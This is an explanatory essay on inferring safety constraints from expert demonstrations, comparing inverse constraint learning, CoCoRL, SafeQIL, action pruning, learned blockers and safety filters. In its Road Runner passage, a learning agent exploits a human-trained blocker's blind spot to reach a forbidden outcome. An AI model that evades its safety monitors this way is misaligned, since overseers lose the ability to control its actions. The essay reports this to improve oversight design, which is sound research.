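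Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a function f over the T steps of a run under policy π. The learner knows the reward r and has a set F of candidate constraints, each of which assigns a cost to every action in every state. Writing π<sub>E</sub> for the expert's policy, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c\in F}\;\big[J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big]\le 0 .$$

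In words, the learner wants the highest reward it can get without incurring more cost than the expert under any candidate constraint. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a first candidate constraint c.
2. Find the policy that earns the most reward while incurring no more cost under c than the expert does. The algorithm does this by subtracting λc from the reward, with a penalty weight λ that rises while the policy is too costly and falls otherwise.
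3. Choose a new c that assigns as much cost as possible to the policies found so far and as little as possible to the expert.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

If we treat a collapse as a hidden cost in the delivery robot example, the known reward for crossing is 0.9. If the first candidate assigns no cost to anything, the robot crosses the bridge every day. The constraint player then puts a cost on crossing, because the expert never crosses. The expert incurs none of this cost, so the robot may not incur any either, and it switches to route A. It now behaves exactly like the expert, so no candidate can distinguish the two, and the game ends with a constraint against crossing.

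Kim and colleagues prove that one of the constraints found along the way is good enough to use. Let c\* be the true constraint, which they assume is among the candidates. For at least one of the constraints in the sequence, the best policy π under that constraint satisfies

$$J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\;\le\;\bar\varepsilon\,T\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,r)\;\ge\;J(\pi_E,r).$$

Here ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret per step, measured against the single candidate that would have best separated the learner's policies from the expert. It tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, so with enough rounds the learner is at least about as safe as the expert and earns at least as much reward.

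The claim about reward follows from step 2. The limit is the expert's own cost, so the expert's policy always meets it, and the best policy within the limit must earn at least as much reward as the expert's.

To establish safety, the proof compares the constraint player's choices with c\*. Low regret means that the chosen constraints separated the learner's policies from the expert almost as well as c\* would have. But step 2 keeps each policy's cost at or below the expert's under that round's constraint. Averaged over the rounds, the learner's true cost can therefore exceed the expert's by at most ε̄T, and at least one policy must do no worse than this average.

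### What the theorem promises if the expert is suboptimal

Neither half of the proof assumes that the expert is optimal, a point Kim and colleagues had not fully appreciated until an anonymous reviewer raised it. If the expert takes route A out of habit, the theorem still guarantees that the robot will be about as safe as the expert and earn at least 0.6 a day. But a robot that always takes A already meets that guarantee. The game described above ends with a constraint against crossing even if the bridge is sound, because the demonstrations and the known reward are the same either way. If the bridge is sound, the theorem still holds, but the robot earns 0.3 a day less than it could by crossing.

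How far the learner can improve on the expert depends on the candidate constraints. Suppose F contains every possible assignment of costs to states and actions. If the robot took an action in some state more often than the expert does, some candidate would assign a cost to only that action in that state, and the robot would exceed the expert's cost. The only policy left is one that takes every action in every state exactly as often as the expert. Gaurav and colleagues prove similarly that an idealised version of their method converges to the expert's policy, because it eventually makes every other policy infeasible.

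Now suppose the designers know that speed is the only danger on these roads, so every candidate constraint is a speed limit. The expert drives route A at 50 km/h. Any speed limit that allows this also allows the robot to drive along B at 50 km/h, so the robot takes B and earns 0.9. The theorem guarantees that this is safe only if the true constraint is a speed limit, because otherwise the true constraint isn't among the candidates. The robot improves on the expert, but only because the designers already knew that the bridge was sound.

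The guarantee has other limits. It covers expected cost, so it allows the learner as many rare disasters as the expert has, plus a little more. Kim and colleagues don't account for the errors from having only a finite number of demonstrations. The policy player must also try policies that break the true constraint, often starting with one that ignores danger. This is harmless in a simulator, but a robot on a real bridge might be destroyed in the first round.

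### Learning from several tasks

The usual failure of inverse constraint learning is to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues try to reduce this by using demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. In a kitchen, for example, a robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or cleaning dishes. Each task takes the expert to different places, and anything the expert does safely in one task becomes permissible in the others. If the expert crosses the bridge to reach customers on the far bank, the learner can no longer explain the choice of route A by a ban on crossing.

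The multi-task game has one policy player for each task and a single constraint player, who must choose a constraint that all the experts satisfy. If the tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the resulting constraint also works on new tasks, where with high probability the learner's average cost and reward are nearly as good as the expert's, or better. The number of tasks required grows with the square of the run length, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

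Kim and colleagues also work out when the learner could identify the true constraint exactly. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and its expected cost is then the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the costs. An optimal expert who could earn more by breaking the constraint will go right up to the limit. All such experts therefore have the same expected cost, and each extra one provides another equation for the unknown costs. If ρ<sub>i</sub> is the list of frequencies for expert i, the equations are

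$$\langle \rho_i-\rho_{i+1},\,c^*\rangle=0 .$$

If no expert's policy is a mixture of the others, determining c\* up to a scaling factor takes as many experts as there are state-action pairs. For a grid with 100 cells and four possible moves in each, that would be 400 experts, each doing a different task.

This result requires optimal experts. An expert who stops short of the limit has a lower expected cost than the others, so that expert's equation is false. The lemma also requires each policy to lie in the interior of the set of possible policies, which means each expert takes every available action at least occasionally. If an expert never takes route B, this condition fails, and the lemma doesn't establish whether B is safe. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal anyway, because a learner needs to know the constraint only where it has some reason to go.

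When an expert is suboptimal, demonstrations of more tasks help the learner infer the constraints only if the actions the expert needlessly avoids vary from task to task. A driver who dislikes bridges avoids them on every trip, even when crossing one would save an hour. The learner can't distinguish this from a constraint, which also holds whatever the task. More trips by the same driver would make the learner more confident that bridges are forbidden. Demonstrations by other drivers might help, if those drivers don't share the dislike.

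### Experiments with simulated robots

Kim and colleagues tested the single-task game on a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward by moving forwards. In one experiment the true constraint was a speed limit of 0.75, and in another it was a sloping line that the robot shouldn't cross. The learner received 20 demonstrations and considered only linear functions of speed or position, so it had to learn little more than one number.

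After ten rounds, the learned speed limit was within 0.006 of the true limit, and the learned slope was correct to three decimal places. The learner earned slightly more reward than the expert in both experiments. Its cost was 134 lower than the expert's in the position experiment and 22 higher in the speed experiment.

An adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method did much worse. In the position experiment, its cost was 1,958 higher than the expert's and its reward was 385 lower. Kim and colleagues had to replace the original sampling step because it isn't feasible for runs of over 1,000 steps in a 30-dimensional space, so this isn't quite a test of the original method.

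The experiments simulated suboptimal experts by adding random noise to every action in the demonstrations. The learner no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but it earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe. Noise is the easiest kind of suboptimality to deal with, though, because a noisy expert has no fixed habits that resemble a constraint. An expert who never looks at the bridge would be a much harder test. The test was also easier because the learner chose from a narrow set of candidate constraints, which kept it from forbidding particular actions merely because the expert hadn't taken them.

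The multi-task experiment used a maze of 100 cells, 36 of them walls, with ten goals in the rightmost column. The simulated robot could pass through walls, with a penalty of 1 per step, so the policy player could break the constraint without getting stuck. With demonstrations for one goal, the learner found all 36 wall cells but also marked 15 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals. Training ten separate networks and averaging their outputs didn't fix this error. When a single network learned from all ten tasks together, its map matched the true maze in every cell.

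Other researchers have used the multi-task game to train functions that help a controller stay within a safe region (*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, 2025).

### Methods that assume less, and what they still assume

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) starts from a practical case of a safe but suboptimal expert. Automatic controllers and careful human monitoring keep power networks safe but may not run them efficiently. A learner could infer the safety rules from past operation and then look for a better policy that follows them.

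Their main result simplifies Kim and colleagues' game, which has three nested levels: the constraint, the penalty weight λ and the policy. If the set of candidate constraints includes every positive multiple of each candidate c, then λc is also a candidate, so the learner can drop λ and learn the penalty directly. The problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward from behaviour. However, this set of candidates no longer meets a condition of Kim and colleagues' theorem, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

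On five simulated robots, the simplified method with some practical additions earned more reward before the first violation than an established method with all three levels. It also had fewer episodes with violations by most of the statistics that Hugessen and colleagues report. But their formal set-up assumes that the expert is optimal under the constraint, an assumption the power-network example doesn't satisfy. They also tested "sub-optimal" demonstrations, but 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations in these tests broke the constraint, so the expert was unsafe rather than safe and inefficient. The learner's violation rate was near zero, but the tests don't show whether it can improve on a cautious operator.

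The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs no dangerous trial runs. It is called Counterfactual KKT, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. If a small change to an optimal expert's actions would increase the reward, some constraint must rule out that change.

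The learner first uses the demonstrations to train a model of how the robot moves. It then randomly changes short stretches of the expert's behaviour and simulates the altered runs in this model, so the real robot never has to carry them out. For each run it estimates the reward, including the reward that would come afterwards. It treats the runs whose estimated reward is higher than the expert's as examples of danger, and trains a neural network to give them a high constraint value.

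This argument is the same as the earlier one about runs that score better than the expert's, except that a learned model replaces the known dynamics. Zhang and colleagues prove that an altered run with a higher return must break the constraint, assuming that the expert is globally optimal and the learner's estimates are exact. They don't expect these assumptions to hold exactly in practice, and use the rule as an approximation. For a safe but suboptimal expert, the rule can be badly wrong, because the learner treats any safe improvement it finds as an unsafe example to train on. For example, if the bridge is sound, the model correctly predicts that crossing would earn 0.9, and the learner wrongly concludes from this that it must not cross.

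Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe areas in four simulated mazes, with 1 being a perfect match. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, the main earlier method that learns from fixed data. On five simulated robots, Counterfactual KKT reduced the number of steps in violation by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour to learn from. On a simulated ant, for instance, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, while the reward fell by about 10%.

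One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that a less than optimal expert, by keeping further from the edge than necessary, can make the forbidden area look larger than it is. In a simpler experiment, the learner was told that the robot had to stay on one side of a boundary and only had to locate it. For one robot, the learner estimated the boundary at −2.98, close to the true value of −3.0. For another robot with the same true boundary, the estimate was −2.05, which ruled out a strip of safe ground almost one unit wide. Zhang and colleagues note that this second robot's demonstrations fitted the conditions for optimality less well.

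A third approach skips the inference from higher rewards and treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) does this with an algorithm called SafeQIL, which uses a classifier to estimate how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations. In familiar states, the learner mainly collects the normal reward and can improve on the expert by ordinary reinforcement learning. In unfamiliar states, it receives a penalty instead, and the algorithm discourages it from valuing an action more highly than the expert's action in the most similar demonstrated state.

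The demonstrations have to be safe, but the algorithm doesn't explicitly require them to be optimal. However, the proof of the theorem behind it assumes that no policy can do better than the expert from a demonstrated state. The penalty also steers the learner away from any improvement that passes through states the expert never visited, such as a sound bridge the expert never crossed.

Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks from a person using a keyboard. None of the demonstrations incurred any safety cost. The table compares the person with SafeQIL and with a standard learner that ignores safety.

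| Task | Human reward (cost 0) | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL cost | Unconstrained reward | Unconstrained cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 | 5.3 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 49.2 |
| Drive in a circle | 24.3 | 27.1 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 392.2 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 | −3.8 | 70.1 | 19.5 | 299.3 |
| Push an object | 7.5 | −0.6 | 57.2 | 1.5 | 245.4 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30% to 92% lower than the unconstrained learner's, and Papadopoulos and Vouros judge that it trades off reward and cost more reliably than earlier methods. It was still less safe than the human on every task and earned less reward on three of the four. On the circle task it earned slightly more, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

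More demonstrations generally made SafeQIL and the competing methods perform worse. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so the demonstrations showed conflicting actions in similar situations. In principle, a wider range of safe behaviour should help a learner distinguish the actions an expert avoids because they are dangerous from those the expert avoids out of habit. It did help in the ten-task maze, but here the extra variety seems to have made learning harder.

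On the goal task, the unconstrained learner got 2.4 times as much reward as the human. It probably got some of the extra reward by driving through hazards that the human avoided, and some by steering more efficiently than a person can with a keyboard. The demonstrations don't show how much of the extra reward a safe learner could get.

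## Building a set of safe policies from safe behaviour alone

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), infers which behaviour is safe using only what experts did. Most methods that infer danger from what an expert avoids also need to know what the expert wanted. If several people have all driven safely, a learner can drive in any of the ways they did without knowing where any of them was going. CoCoRL also identifies some safe ways of driving that none of them used.

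### Turning demonstrations into constraints

CoCoRL describes each action in each state by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, its *features*. A driving feature might be 1 when the car is speeding and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights φ. A policy's expected cost then depends only on its expected feature totals, **f**(π):

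$$\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J(\pi)=\phi\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi).$$

The experts may all have different rewards, but they must share the same constraints. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate the feature totals of each expert's policy by averaging over recorded runs. Each policy becomes a point in a space with one dimension per feature.
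2. Find the *convex hull* of these points. With two features, this is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around pins at the points.
3. Write each side of the hull as a limit on a weighted sum of the features. These limits have the same form as cost limits, so they can serve as constraints.
4. Take a new reward and use a standard constrained learning algorithm to find the best policy that respects these limits.

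Suppose a survey drone has two features, the expected minutes per flight over houses (h) and over a park (p). A privacy rule limits the total to 6 minutes, but the learner doesn't know this. Three human operators fly safely, with averages of (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 2). Ignoring discounting, the hull is a triangle with these sides:

$$2h+p\ge 5,\qquad h+3p\le 10,\qquad h\le 2p.$$

An equal mixture of the three policies averages (2.33, 2). It lies inside the triangle, so CoCoRL certifies it as safe, and its true total is only 4.33 minutes. A policy at (5, 1) is also safe, with a total of exactly 6, but it breaks the third inequality, so the learner may not use it. If a new client pays 2 for each minute over houses and 1 for each minute over the park, the learner's best choice is (4, 2), which earns 10, while (5, 1) would earn 11.

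The triangle also leaves out a drone that stays on the ground, at (0, 0). The algorithm has no information that the rule restricts flying over houses rather than requiring a minimum amount of filming. If the designers know that extra minutes over either area can never make a flight safer, they can add every policy that spends no more time over houses, and no more over the park, than some policy in the triangle. This would let the drone stay on the ground, but it still wouldn't certify (5, 1).

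### Why mixtures are safe

Mixing two safe policies is safe because it averages their costs. Since costs depend only on feature totals, the same is true of any policy whose totals are a weighted average of theirs, however the learner produces it. With weight λ on the first policy,

$$J(\bar\pi)=\phi\cdot\big[\lambda\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_2)\big]=\lambda J(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J(\pi_2)\le\xi .$$

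The same argument works for any number of policies and constraints. The learner doesn't need to know the weights φ, because the inequality holds for every set of weights under which the demonstrations are safe.

The simplest way to mix policies is to pick one at random before each run and follow it throughout, which is how *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) defines a mixed policy. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) notes that how often the mixture visits each state is then a weighted average of how often the individual policies visit it.

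Averaging the policies' action probabilities at every step doesn't necessarily average their costs, because a policy's expected total cost is neither convex nor concave in its action probabilities (*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, 2024). For example, if one driver avoids a barrier by steering left twice and another by steering right twice, a learner that averages their policies will steer once in each direction on half of its trips, return to the middle and hit the barrier.

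A learner can still combine the drivers into a single policy if it weights each one by how often that driver reaches the current state. Let μ<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that expert i takes action a in state s, and let λ<sub>i</sub> be the expert's share of the mixture. A general formula given by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, yields

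$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mu_i(s,a)}{\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_{a'}\mu_i(s,a')} .$$

Only the left-hand driver is ever one lane left of the middle. In that state the right-hand driver has a weight of zero, so the learner steers left again and misses the barrier.

### What safety requires and what optimality requires

The safety guarantee only requires the demonstrations to be safe. The experts can be slow, lazy or confused about their goals, and every policy in the hull will still respect the true limits. This is an advantage over methods that treat whatever an expert avoids as dangerous.

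The guarantee can fail if a hidden cost depends on something the features leave out, because two policies can then have identical totals and different costs. The learner also needs accurate totals, but it has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Lindner and colleagues prove that with enough runs per expert, there is a high probability that the costs of policies in the estimated hull exceed the limits by at most a small margin. Halving the margin takes about four times as many runs. A stricter version draws a region of uncertainty around each point and keeps only the policies that would be in the hull no matter where the true points lie in those regions. If the regions are large, there may be no such policies.

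Finding the best safe policy requires much more of the experts. Lindner and colleagues prove that CoCoRL converges to it as the number of demonstrations grows, if the demonstrations are optimal, the rewards are weighted sums of the features, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the experts' tasks. Under these conditions, the best safe policy for any task is at a corner of the true safe set. Each expert demonstrates a corner, so the learner loses reward on a new task only if no expert has yet demonstrated the corner that is best for that task.

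Suppose the drone could achieve any combination of minutes. The true safe set would then be a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6). If each corner is best for a third of tasks, the chance that a new task needs an undemonstrated corner after ten demonstrations is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. When the learner doesn't know how common each kind of task is, the theorem gives a number of demonstrations k that is always enough to keep this chance below δ with N corners:

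$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)} .$$

For three corners and δ = 0.1, this comes to 101 demonstrations. The number of corners can rise steeply with the number of features. In a test with a single state, CoCoRL needed more demonstrations as the number of features grew, but the number of constraints made no noticeable difference.

If the experts are safe but suboptimal, the hull may never reach the corners. For example, if all the drone operators land after 4 minutes out of habit, more demonstrations will not extend the hull past a total of 4 minutes, and the learner will never find out that 6 minutes is allowed.

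Lindner and colleagues also prove convergence for one kind of suboptimal expert, who chooses at random among all the safe policies but favours those with higher rewards. Such an expert will eventually demonstrate something close to every safe policy. But with four features, ten corners, a discount factor of 0.9 and a moderate preference for reward (β = 1 in their model), by their formula it would take about 10¹⁸ demonstrations to bring the chance of any loss below 10%. The formula is very loose, so the real number could be far smaller. The larger problem is that this expert, like one whose actions are merely noisy, is assumed to have no fixed habits.

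### Why the set cannot safely be larger

The learner rejects (5, 1), even though it is safe, because it has no way to tell that it is. The real rule might be that a drone must spend no more than twice as long over houses as over the park, perhaps because its permit is for surveying trees. All three operators obey this rule, but (5, 1) breaks it.

Lindner and colleagues generalise this to prove that the hull is maximal. Any policy outside the hull lies beyond at least one of its faces, and that face could be the true constraint. The demonstrations would look the same in that case, and the experts could even be optimal, since every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Without further information, any method that certifies a policy outside the hull therefore risks certifying an unsafe one.

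If the learner also knows that the rule limits total minutes, but not what the limit is, the flight at (4, 2) shows that the limit is at least 6. The learner can then accept any pair that totals 6 minutes or less, including (5, 1).

With optimal experts, a learner can also prove that some policies are unsafe. Suppose the reward of the operator at (4, 2) is a weighted sum of the two features, and is higher at (4, 2) than at the other two demonstrated policies. Moving further in the same direction, away from both of them, must then increase the reward. The point (6.5, 2) lies in that direction, so it must be unsafe, because otherwise the operator would have preferred it.

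This reasoning fails when the experts are suboptimal. The operator at (2, 1) is well inside the true safe set, and the same argument would wrongly declare (1.5, 0) unsafe, although that policy flies over houses for only a minute and a half. The certified hull contains no such errors because it doesn't depend on the operators being optimal. Policies that are neither in the hull nor provably unsafe remain undecided, and Lindner and colleagues suggest that a learner could use them to decide which demonstrations to collect next.

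### Why a learned reward is not enough

Lindner and colleagues prove that a learner can arrive at unsafe policies if it treats the expert's avoidance of danger as part of their reward and infers that whole reward by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. This can happen even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

The problem arises when the best safe policy has to be random. In the earlier example, where route B had a 2% chance of a crash and the limit on expected cost was 0.01, the best safe policy took each route half the time. A learner that ignores the limit must infer that both routes are equally rewarding, since otherwise the expert would always take the better one. Always taking B is then also optimal, but its expected cost is 0.02, twice the limit. A problem without constraints always has an optimal policy that isn't random, so no choice of reward can make the random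 policy the only optimal one.

Learning a shared penalty for danger doesn't solve the problem either. With rewards of 0.6 on route A and 0.9 on route B, a penalty of 0.3 on B would explain why the expert is willing to mix the two. If the next customer pays more and B earns 1.2, the expert still has to split the trips evenly, but the penalty would have to be 0.6. A single penalty can't explain both cases, even though the safety limit is the same. Kim and colleagues note that their method avoids this problem because it rescales the learned constraint for each task.

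Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the first result depends on there being several optimal policies. If the learner and the expert both get a suitable bonus for acting randomly, each reward has only one optimal policy, and a reward inferred without constraints can reproduce the expert exactly, though it may still fail to transfer. In their example, an expert chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and is allowed to take the second at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, the expert would take it 88% of the time. A learner that doesn't know about the limit sees the expert take the second action 75% of the time and infers that the rewards differ by about 1.1 instead of 2. It copies the expert correctly, but if someone removed the limit, it would still choose the second action 75% of the time.

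### Experiments in grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10 × 10 grids with 20 rewarding cells and 10 cells that the learner could visit only a limited number of times. They compared it with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, one of which was given the experts' true rewards and had to infer only the penalty. They also included an idealised imitator, which had perfect copies of all the demonstrated policies and used whichever earned the most reward on the new task.

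Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies and approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the inverse reinforcement learning methods learned safe policies. The idealised imitator did exactly as well as CoCoRL on the original tasks and when the rewarding cells moved, but its policies became unsafe when the grid was changed so that every move went as intended. During the demonstrations, one move in five had gone in a random direction.

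CoCoRL can cope with such a change because its constraints apply to feature totals rather than particular actions. If the environment changes but the true cost weights and limits stay the same, any policy with totals inside the old hull is still safe. The learner has to find new actions that produce those totals, whereas the imitator repeats actions that now have different results.

The second experiment used a simulated four-way intersection. Lindner and colleagues generated demonstrations by optimising driving policies for different destinations and preferences, all under the same four limits on speeding, driving too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. The limits were fairly loose, allowing speeding in up to 20% of steps and collisions in up to 5%, so a policy could count as safe and still drive badly.

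Every policy that CoCoRL found inside the hull was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations these policies also earned high rewards. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then defaulted to standing still before the intersection, which earned no reward. The safety guarantee covers only the policy the search returns. The search tries random candidates, some of which break the limits, so it should be run in a simulator.

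Inverse reinforcement learning earned reasonable rewards here and usually avoided crashes, since crashing also lowered the reward. But it often broke limits that conflicted with reaching the destination quickly, such as the speed and distance limits. The idealised imitator did better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks, partly because it didn't rely on a search that could fail. When the surrounding drivers became more aggressive, CoCoRL's policies stayed safe but the imitator's did not.

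In the most interesting test, all the demonstrations showed left or right turns, and the new task was to go straight. CoCoRL learned to do this safely, but the imitator couldn't because it had been trained only on turns.

This result depends on which features Lindner and colleagues chose beforehand. The simulator recorded nine, including the direction the car took, but they built the hull from only the four that measured hazards. With all nine, every demonstration would have had a total of zero for going straight, and so would every policy in the hull. They say the method also works with all nine, but then needs more varied demonstrations to learn that the other five are harmless, which is knowledge they supplied themselves in this experiment by leaving those features out.

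### Does the learner only replay old behaviour?

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL forces the learner "to simply replay previous expert behavior", and that it therefore can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on new tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the objection and describes the inferred constraint as pessimistic and worst-case.

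The objection is correct when the reward is a weighted sum of the same features and the environment stays the same. The highest reward in the hull is then always at a corner, and every corner is a policy that some expert has demonstrated, so the learner can do no better than pick the best demonstrated policy. This is why the idealised imitator matched CoCoRL on the unchanged grids. The objection is wrong about the intersection, where the car went straight on without having seen anyone do so. Many policies can have the same hazard totals, and the learner can choose among them.

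The hull is also maximal, since a learner that knows only the features and the safe demonstrations can't accept anything outside it without risking a violation. Kim and colleagues' method can go further only because it also starts from known rewards and a set of candidate constraints.

For the delivery robot, whether CoCoRL rules out the bridge depends on which features the designers choose. If a feature records bridge crossings and every expert takes route A, the hull contains only policies that stay off the bridge. If the only feature is speed, CoCoRL will certify both routes as equally safe. The designers have then assumed that the bridge is sound, just as they would by including only speed limits in a set of candidate constraints.

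## Experts who mark danger directly

A driver who tells the robot to keep off the bridge on route B removes most of the guesswork about why the driver never goes that way. Without the ban, the robot can infer danger from the driver's avoidance only if the driver knew that B was faster and wanted the reward. For the ban to work, the driver only needs to know that the bridge is rotten. The driver may not know which of the other routes is best, and the robot is free to find out.

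An expert can also mark how dangerous different places are by taking more care in some than in others. This gives a learner more information than a ban does about how bad an accident would be, but it is easier to misread.

### Action pruning

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes *action pruning*, in which a program sits between the learner and its environment and passes on only the actions the expert permits. If the learner proposes a forbidden action, the program blocks it, leaves the learner in the same state and gives it a large negative reward. In a grid with lava pits, a learner that tries to step into the lava stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or less. The method works with any learning algorithm, because the learner receives only states and rewards, with nothing to show whether a penalty came from the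 lava or from a person. If there are finitely many states and actions, the program can store the bans in a table, and the expert can stop watching after the learner has tried every catastrophic action once.

Pruning preserves the optimal policy as long as the expert never forbids an optimal action. Abel and colleagues give a rule that ensures this even if the expert's knowledge is rough. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest expected discounted reward available after taking action a in state s, and suppose that the expert's estimate Q<sub>H</sub>(s, a) is never wrong by more than β. The expert then permits only the actions in

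$$H(s)=\Big\{a:\;Q_H(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_{a'}Q_H(s,a')-2\beta\Big\}.$$

The optimal action is never eliminated. The expert may underestimate its value by up to β and overestimate another action's value by up to β, so the optimal action can look at most 2β worse than the other. By similar reasoning, any action that remains is at most 4β worse than the optimal one.

Abel and colleagues then state that the learner's whole policy is within 4β of optimal, but this doesn't follow, because the learner can repeat its mistake. Suppose one action earns 1 at every step and another earns 0.6, with a discount factor of 0.99. Taking the worse action once loses 0.4, so pruning with β = 0.1 may not remove it, and a learner that takes it at every step loses a discounted total of 40.

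The rule also prioritizes optimality over safety. With the same discount factor, keeping to route A in the deadly world is worth 60 and crossing the bridge is worth 0. The rule is certain to forbid the crossing only if β is below 15, so an expert with less precise estimates might allow it. An expert who knows that the bridge is rotten would do better to ignore the rule and forbid the crossing. The optimal policy would still be allowed, since it never crosses a rotten bridge.

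In a test on a simplified version of Pong, a program stood in for the expert and blocked any move that would break a speed limit. An unprotected learner nearly caught up with the protected one after 400,000 actions, but its total reward over the whole period was about five times worse.

### Training a classifier to take over from a person

A table of bans is no use to a learner that sees a different image at almost every step. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, therefore trained a classifier to imitate the person who does the blocking. Their method, human intervention training, has three stages:

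1. A new learner starts playing a slowed-down Atari game. For about 4.5 hours a person watches every frame, blocks catastrophic actions and usually substitutes safe ones. The learner receives a penalty for each attempt.
2. The researchers train a neural network, the *blocker*, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would intervene. They set its threshold low, so that it blocks some harmless actions rather than miss a catastrophe.
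3. The blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The learner may try anything that the blocker lets through.

Each game had its own definition of a catastrophe. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 of them in every game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with human and blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
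| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

The overseers, two of the researchers, only had to see a catastrophe coming and know one action that would avert it, such as moving the paddle up. They didn't need to be good at the games. The learner still mastered Pong by learning from the score. An expert who only forbids actions therefore doesn't limit how well the learner can perform, provided the best policy is still allowed.

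Saunders and colleagues trained another learner that still received penalties after the human phase but was no longer blocked, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. The reason, at least in Pong, seems to be forgetting. Even after a learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped attempting such actions only when the researchers turned off learning and removed the randomness from its choices. The blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

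The game Road Runner shows how a blocker can fail. A player who dies at the right moment on Level 1 gets to repeat part of it, and an unskilled player scores more that way than by going on to Level 2. The first blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It waited in the top right corner of the screen for its enemy, the Coyote, to kill it. The blocker didn't recognise the danger, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A learner that gains from a forbidden outcome is in effect searching for the blocker's mistakes, so a blocker that passes an ordinary test may still fail in use.

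The method also takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where t<sub>human</sub> is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N<sub>cat</sub> is the number of attempted catastrophes that the blocker needs as examples. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or about four and a half hours. A learner that already avoided most catastrophes would have a ρ of around 100,000, and the same 120 examples would take 110 days. The safer the learner is to begin with, the longer a person has to watch it. Something similar happened in Space Invaders, where the learner reacted to the first blocks by staying to the left of the barriers. Collecting examples for the other barriers would have taken about 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes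 in other parts of the screen.

### Filters that look further ahead

All three Atari catastrophes were avoidable at the last moment. Abel and colleagues point out that a fast car is different, because an overseer who waits until it is about to hit something can't prevent the crash. In more recent *safety filters*, people specify which states count as failures, and an algorithm works out which earlier actions make failure unavoidable.

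*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter of this kind. Ω\* is the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. The filter permits an action if every possible next state is in Ω\*, and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this condition. A learner behind the filter never fails during training, and the best policy it can find earns as much reward as the best safe policy without the filter. The proof works because everything that gets through the filter is safe and the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the learner chooses from exactly the set of safe policies.

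With a perfect filter, the delivery robot could cross a sound bridge and would never cross a rotten one. Such a filter is hard to build because it would have to tell sound bridges from rotten ones. The definition is also as strict as a cost limit of zero, which probably no policy could meet on a real road.

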